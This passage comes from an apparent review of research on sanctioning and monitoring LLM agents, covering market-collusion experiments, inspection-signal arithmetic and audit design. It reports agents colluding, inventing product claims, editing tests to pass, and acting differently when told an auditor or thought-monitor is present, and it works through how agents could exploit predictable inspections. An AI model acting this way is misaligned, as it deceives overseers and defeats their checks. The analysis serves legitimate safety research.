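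If the firms compete, each produces about 47 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 per round. If each makes only the product it makes more cheaply, it can sell 60 units at a higher price and earn 1,800. Earlier work had found that language models divide the market this way without being told to. Here the rule protects the firms' customers, so the firms violate it by cooperating with each other.

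Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, no rule prohibited collusion. In the second, the prompt prohibited it, but nobody enforced the prohibition. In the third, a program compared each round's output with fixed thresholds and responded to suspicious patterns with a warning, then fines, then temporary exclusion from the market. Firms could also earn credits that reduced their penalties. Every prompt in this condition included a notice with the firm's current status, the possible penalties and advice on returning to good standing.

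Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of 200. A firm gains about 356 per round by dividing the market, while a 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630. By Becker's reasoning, the 35% fine deters if the chance of being fined in each round is above 56%, and the 100% fine deters if it is above 20%.

The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4, based on how far each firm specialised in one product and how far each product's market was concentrated in one firm. Each condition had 90 runs.

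| Outcome | No rule | Written rule | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (grade 4) | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |

Cohen's d measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. For the collusion grade, d was 1.28 when comparing the enforced rule with no rule, and 1.21 when comparing it with the written rule. For specialisation, d was about 1.5 in both comparisons.

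The 90 runs are not fully independent, because they use only six combinations of models. Enforcement lowered the average grade in all six, by 0.9 to 1.7 compared with no rule. A test that treats each combination as a single observation gives p = 0.031, the lowest value possible with six pairs. The written rule had mixed effects, lowering the average grade from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok-4 Fast firms but raising it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini firms.

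### Separating the fines from the notices

Unlike the written rule, the enforced condition fined firms and gave them notices that changed every round, described the penalties and explained how to avoid them. The comparison included no firms that received notices without fines, or fines without an explanation, so the effect sizes measure the combined effect of fines and notices.

The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one sanction. The first sanction took effect around round 5 on average. So the opening notices were usually not enough to keep firms below the thresholds, and the improvement may have depended on the warnings or fines that followed. However, some of the early sanctions may have been false alarms, because the program also treated similar output levels and simultaneous changes in output as suspicious, and competing firms can show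 both.

The two firms' combined profit per run was about 13,000 lower than with no rule, partly because of the fines themselves. However, there were 4.7 fines per run on average, and even if each had been 1,800, they would explain only about 8,500 of the fall. The firms therefore probably competed more as well, although they could have been responding to either the fines or the notices.

Another problem is that the outcome measure, the collusion grade, is based on specialisation and concentration, the same two quantities the program looked for. A firm that followed the advice in its notices would improve its grade even if it found another way to keep prices high. Average prices would be a better test of whether customers benefited.

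A clearer experiment would run the same market with fines and notices, with fines alone, with notices alone, and with neither. If notices alone worked as well as notices with fines, operators could get the same result without fining agents, at least until the agents noticed that no fines followed. If fines without notices had no effect, the size of the sanction would matter less than how clearly the prompt described it.

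### Why the results conflict

Enforcement sharply reduced collusion in the market, yet punishment slightly lowered contributions in Teo's game. The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Who sanctions | Goal given to agents | What agents read about sanctions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Peers | None | Rules and recent history | Weaker sanctions made little difference |
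| Teo | Peers | None | Possibly only lower earnings | Contributions fell slightly |
| Seyedin and colleagues | A manager agent | Maximise own earnings | Rules and the manager's decisions | More cooperation in most mixed groups |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | A program | Maximise profit | A notice every round | Much less collusion |

Results were better when an institution, rather than peers, imposed sanctions. This is probably partly because a programmed institution sanctions whatever its designer specifies, while the smaller Qwen models often punished the agents that contributed most. Peers also punished little in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, and reinforcement learners stopped giving up reward to sanction others unless designers gave them a reason to continue. But accurate punishment cannot be the whole explanation, since Qwen workers cooperated under managers that never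 punished anyone.

Agents were also told to earn as much as possible in both institutional experiments, but not in the two peer experiments. An agent without that goal has less reason to avoid a fine. Some models pursue their own earnings without being asked, as o1-mini did, but others may do what seems cooperative. These experiments therefore cannot show how much of the difference in results came from the agents' goals and how much came from whether peers or institutions imposed the sanctions.

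The choice of model matters most for how agents behave before anyone sanctions them. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, Llama contributed more than three times as much as o1-mini under the same rules. Sanctions can do little to improve the behavior of a model that already cooperates, so testing them on such a model provides little evidence about deterrence. In the market, where every model combination colluded at first, enforcement improved the behavior of all of them.

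All of these agents had fixed weights, so fixed weights alone cannot explain the conflict, but they do explain why the prompt is so important. The firms read about their status and penalties every round, while Teo's agents may have seen only that their earnings had dropped. The best test would vary only who imposes the sanction, keeping the model, its goal and the notices the same.

All of these results come from models that now have successors. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their games in early 2025, and Warnakulasuriya and colleagues used a Llama model from 2024. The two peer and manager experiments from 2026 also used older models, including Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3, and the market experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The claim that reasoning models free-ride is especially likely to be out of date, because it is based on o1 and o3-mini, which were among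 the first reasoning models. Malenfant tested the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it responded strongly to a stated fee, but the test did not include sanctions.

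## Whether agents learn to comply or to recognise inspections

If violations fall after an operator introduces sanctions, the agents may be complying more in every situation, or only in those where a check is likely. Most evolutionary models cannot represent such selective compliance, because their agents choose from a short list of strategies, such as always complying or always violating. A trained policy instead maps the agent's observations to a probability for each action, so the agent can comply in one situation and violate in another if it can tell them apart.

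### How a sign of inspection weakens a sanction

If an agent gains 4 from a violation, the sanction is 10, and an inspector checks half of all actions, violating yields 4 − 5 = −1 on average. An agent that cannot tell when inspections happen therefore does better by complying.

Now suppose that before each action the agent sees a signal, either "inspection" or "no inspection", that is right 80% of the time. Out of 100 actions, the inspector checks 50. The signal reads "no inspection" before 10 of the checked actions and 40 of the unchecked ones. After a "no inspection" signal, the chance of an inspection is therefore 10/50, or 0.2, and violating yields 4 − 2 = 2. After an "inspection" signal, the chance is 0.8, and violating yields 4 − 8 = −4. The agent does best by violating whenever the signal reads "no inspection", which is half the time.

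To deter these violations, the operator would need a sanction above 4/0.2 = 20. With the sanction still at 10, the operator would have to check more than 73% of actions.

The agent commits violations in 10 of the 50 inspected actions and 40 of the 50 uninspected ones. An operator who judged by the inspections would estimate a violation rate of 20%, but the true rate is 50%. The next table repeats the calculation for other signals.

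| Accuracy of the signal | Sanction needed to deter | Violations in inspected actions, F = 10 | Violations in other actions, F = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | above 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | above 13.3 | 30% | 70% |
| 80% | above 20 | 20% | 80% |
| 90% | above 40 | 10% | 90% |
| 99% | above 400 | 1% | 99% |

In every row from the second down, the agent violates half the time. As the signal improves, the inspection results look better, but the agent's behaviour stays the same.

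An agent can learn to comply only when it is likely to be inspected without having any concept of an inspection. For example, a policy gradient agent might have one parameter for each signal, "inspection" and "no inspection", and start with a 50% chance of violating after either. After about 100 average updates at a learning rate of 0.1, it violates 87% of the time after "no inspection" and 6% of the time after "inspection". The overall violation rate has fallen only to 46%, but inspectors now find violations in 22% of their checks, down from 50%, and might conclude that the sanctions are working. Further training brings the overall rate back towards 50%.

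The task itself can indicate to an agent how likely an inspection is. Agarwal and colleagues let both the solver's behaviour and the auditor's checking rate depend on the prompt, so their condition for deterrence has to hold for each prompt separately. An auditor that checked 80% of answers to hard problems and 20% of answers to easy ones might average 50%, but the solver would still gain by violating on the easy ones.

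Most of the earlier experiments do not show whether compliance would have survived without inspections. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion only while their notices and fines were in force. Wang and colleagues had judges score uninspected answers too, but the inspections were random, so the model could not learn to predict them.

### Could evolutionary models include such a strategy?

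An evolutionary modeller can simply add the selective strategy to the list. With one signal there are four possible strategies, and in the example their average payoffs are:

| Strategy | Average payoff per action |
|---|---|
| Always comply | 0 |
| Always violate | −1 |
| Violate only after "no inspection" | 1 |
| Violate only after "inspection" | −2 |

Under the replicator equation, the strategy of violating only after "no inspection" would take over the population. Imitation and policy gradient therefore lead to the same result once this strategy is available. Perret and colleagues included a similar strategy, an exploiter that cooperates until its partner starts to check less often.

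But Perret and colleagues had to think of the exploiter and write it into the model. Imitation then determined only whether it spread. Three yes-or-no cues distinguish eight situations and allow 256 strategies, and five cues allow more than four billion. A modeller has to guess which strategies matter, whereas training adjusts a policy's behaviour to any cue that affects its reward. If an evolutionary model predicts compliance but doesn't include a strategy that complies selectively, its prediction may not hold for trained agents that can observe signs of inspection.

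### What unpredictable inspections repair

An operator can restore the original threshold by removing the signal. If the inspector chooses at random and the agent observes nothing that depends on that choice, the agent always faces a 0.5 chance of inspection, and a sanction of 10 deters it again. Checking a random sample of logs after the work is finished comes close to this, because the agent acts before anyone has decided what to check.

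Random sampling helps less if the operator inspects only during testing and the agent can tell tests from real work. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study an operator that cannot punish an AI system but can hide whether a task is real. Suppose the system must pass nine tests before deployment, and violates with the same probability in every task because it cannot tell tests from real work. The chance that it passes all nine and then violates in its first real task is at most 3.9%, whatever that probability is. If the system receives a signal that correctly identifies whether a task is real 80% of the time, the maximum rises to about 15%, but using 99 tests would lower it to 1.5%. This fits Chen and colleagues' conclusion that testing can still screen out misaligned systems that have partial information. If the signal were always right, adding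 tests would not help.

Agents may also respond to sanctions by changing what kind of violation they commit. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems. Suppose one violation gains an agent 4 and inspectors always recognise it, while another gains 3 and they recognise it 30% of the time. At q = 0.5 and F = 10, the first yields 4 − 5 = −1 on average and the second yields 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Random inspections would stop the first violation but leave the agent committing the second.

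*Deviant Machines* warns that training penalties can teach evasion in this way unless developers keep the signals they penalise separate from those they monitor. It cites Anthropic's finding that grading pressure on one model line's written reasoning made that reasoning much less useful for monitoring. An operator could follow this advice by using some inspections only for measurement, with no sanction attached, but those inspections would not deter agents from breaking the rules.

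*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models firms under regulation. In the model, the threshold for deterrence rises if AI makes it cheaper for a firm to redesign what it does. Partial investment in AI monitoring can produce a backlog instead of deterrence, especially when people have to review the flagged cases and have little time.

Concealed abilities raise a similar problem. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, assume that an AI agent can hide a capability but cannot fake one it lacks. An inspection can then prove that an agent has a capability, but not that it lacks one. A capable agent must therefore have no reason to pass for a less capable one, but it will have such a reason if the operator responds to every demonstrated ability with tighter limits.

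Collecting more evidence can make up for weak individual checks, but it takes time. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) considers this trade-off for an agent that may be concealing violations. The operator collects noisy audit signals in blocks and can restrict the agent's access when a block looks suspicious. In general, a violation leaves the agent worse off if its gain is smaller than the loss from a restriction, multiplied by the added chance that violating triggers one and discounted for the delay. Suppose the operator receives one signal per period, each signal exposes a violation with probability 0.4, there are no false alarms, and the agent discounts future losses by a factor of 0.9 per period. If a restriction would cause a loss of L, the agent's expected discounted loss is 0.36L when the operator acts after one signal, 0.57L after three and 0.35L after ten, because the longer delay eventually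 outweighs the higher chance of detection.

Unpredictability also does little if inspections rarely happen. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) discusses the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. It argues that agents that watched their peers attack for days without consequences would come to expect less detection, and the mere possibility of being caught would no longer deter them. Its model does not include this learning, but the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent initially estimates the chance of inspection at 50% and gives that estimate the weight of ten observations. After seeing three violations go unchecked, it lowers its estimate to 5/13, or 38%, which is below the 40% needed to deter it in the example.

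### Telling agents that an auditor will look

Experimenters can signal an inspection by adding a notice to the prompt, and can remove it for comparison. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used such a notice to test whether coding agents take fewer shortcuts when they expect a human to review their work. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In the prompt, they told agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted once all tests passed. Editing the test file or changing the program to satisfy the faulty test counted as a violation.

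In half the episodes, Ozer and Nti told the agent in the prompt that a human auditor would review every file change afterwards. They also varied the pressure on the agent: none, repeated criticism for failure, or a threat of shutdown. Each model attempted every task once in each of the six conditions, so each percentage in the table covers 60 episodes.

| Model | Violations without the note | Violations with the note |
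|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% |

Across the five models in the registered plan, the note multiplied the odds of a violation by 0.60 (95% interval 0.35 to 1.02). The p-value was 0.060, or 0.093 after correcting for testing several hypotheses, so the planned test did not confirm an effect. Adding the two later models lowered the odds ratio to 0.29 (0.18 to 0.47), but almost all of the additional effect came from Kimi K3.

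With the note about the auditor, the share of violating episodes in which the model considered detection in its reasoning rose from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen. Yet neither model violated noticeably less. This isn't strong evidence against deterrence, because the note did not mention a penalty.

A clearer rule had a much larger effect than the note. Ozer and Nti later added a one-sentence instruction that the specification took priority and that the agent should leave a contradictory test failing and report it. None of the seven models violated in 280 episodes, although the prompt did not mention an auditor. The five models that ever violated had done so in 88% of the matching episodes without this instruction. The instruction also made reporting the conflict an acceptable outcome, so it may have reduced the gain from violating as well as clarifying the rule. Either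 way, many of the original violations probably came from conflicting instructions rather than from a judgment that nobody would check.

Ozer and Nti scored the code for compliance in the same way whether or not the prompt mentioned an auditor. Kimi K3's code had violations in 43% of tasks when the prompt included this note and 95% when it did not, so an operator who tested it only with the note would have underestimated its violations. The models' weights did not change during the experiment, so the results show that some models already behave differently when they expect a review, but not that sanctions taught them to.

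Telling agents that they will be monitored can make their behaviour worse. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a test that implicitly prompted some agents to collude in a market. They colluded significantly more when the prompt also said that someone would monitor their thoughts. Two small DeepSeek models rated the agents' written reasoning, and their ratings showed no noticeable increase in signs of collusion, so an inspector who read only the reasoning would have missed the change in behaviour.

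### Penalties with a tolerance band

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied agents that lose reputation and sales when they break the rules. Language models acted as competing merchants and wrote their own product listings. A merchant broke the rules by inventing product attributes. The platform could not check the claims and saw only customer complaints, some of which came from satisfied customers by mistake.

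The platform ignored complaints within a tolerance band, whose upper limit was slightly above the rate of mistaken complaints. Above that limit, a merchant's reputation fell in proportion to the excess. Each excess complaint lowered reputation more for highly rated merchants, because buyers were less likely to question those merchants' claims. Honest merchants kept all their sales with the band and 89% without it. A tolerance band can therefore protect compliant agents from false alarms, but it also lets a few violations go unpunished.

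The penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants invented. Violations fell only when a merchant also received a note, after its score had dropped, telling it to watch its reputation and reconsider what might have lowered it. Merchants given both the penalty and this note invented a smaller share of the attributes they added than merchants given a neutral note and no penalty. The difference was 57 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B and 62 for Llama-3.3-70B, the two open models, compared with 17 for GPT-4.1-mini and 34 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. These figures are for a version in which the note stayed in the merchant's context.

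When the note appeared only after a drop in reputation, merchants became more honest until their reputation recovered, then went back to inventing attributes. In effect, they were responding to a sign of recent punishment. Yang and colleagues interpret the restraint as self-interest, since merchants lied freely when lying had no effect on their sales. But no group received the note without a penalty, so the text alone might have produced the restraint.

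The marketplace experiment measured actual violations by comparing each listing with the product's true attributes, which the platform never saw. It did this both for merchants under the penalty and for those whose reputation stayed high whatever they wrote. But under the penalty, complaints counted in every round, so the experiment does not show whether merchants would have complied in rounds when they knew complaints did not count.

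The researchers also told some merchants to exploit the band by lying just enough to avoid a penalty. These merchants lied more than that, inventing between 47% and 77% of the attributes they added, and their reputations collapsed. They still misled 24–35% of buyers, at least ten times the 2.3% that a merchant keeping exactly to the edge of the band would have misled.

A merchant trained on its own sales might do better at this than a model following a prompt, because each penalty would correct its behaviour. The share of buyers it could harm while staying within the band depends on how reliable the complaints are. That share rises from 2.3% to 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complain, and to 12.5% if the rate of mistaken complaints rises from 5% to 20%. If misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones, a merchant can invent almost anything without leaving the band.
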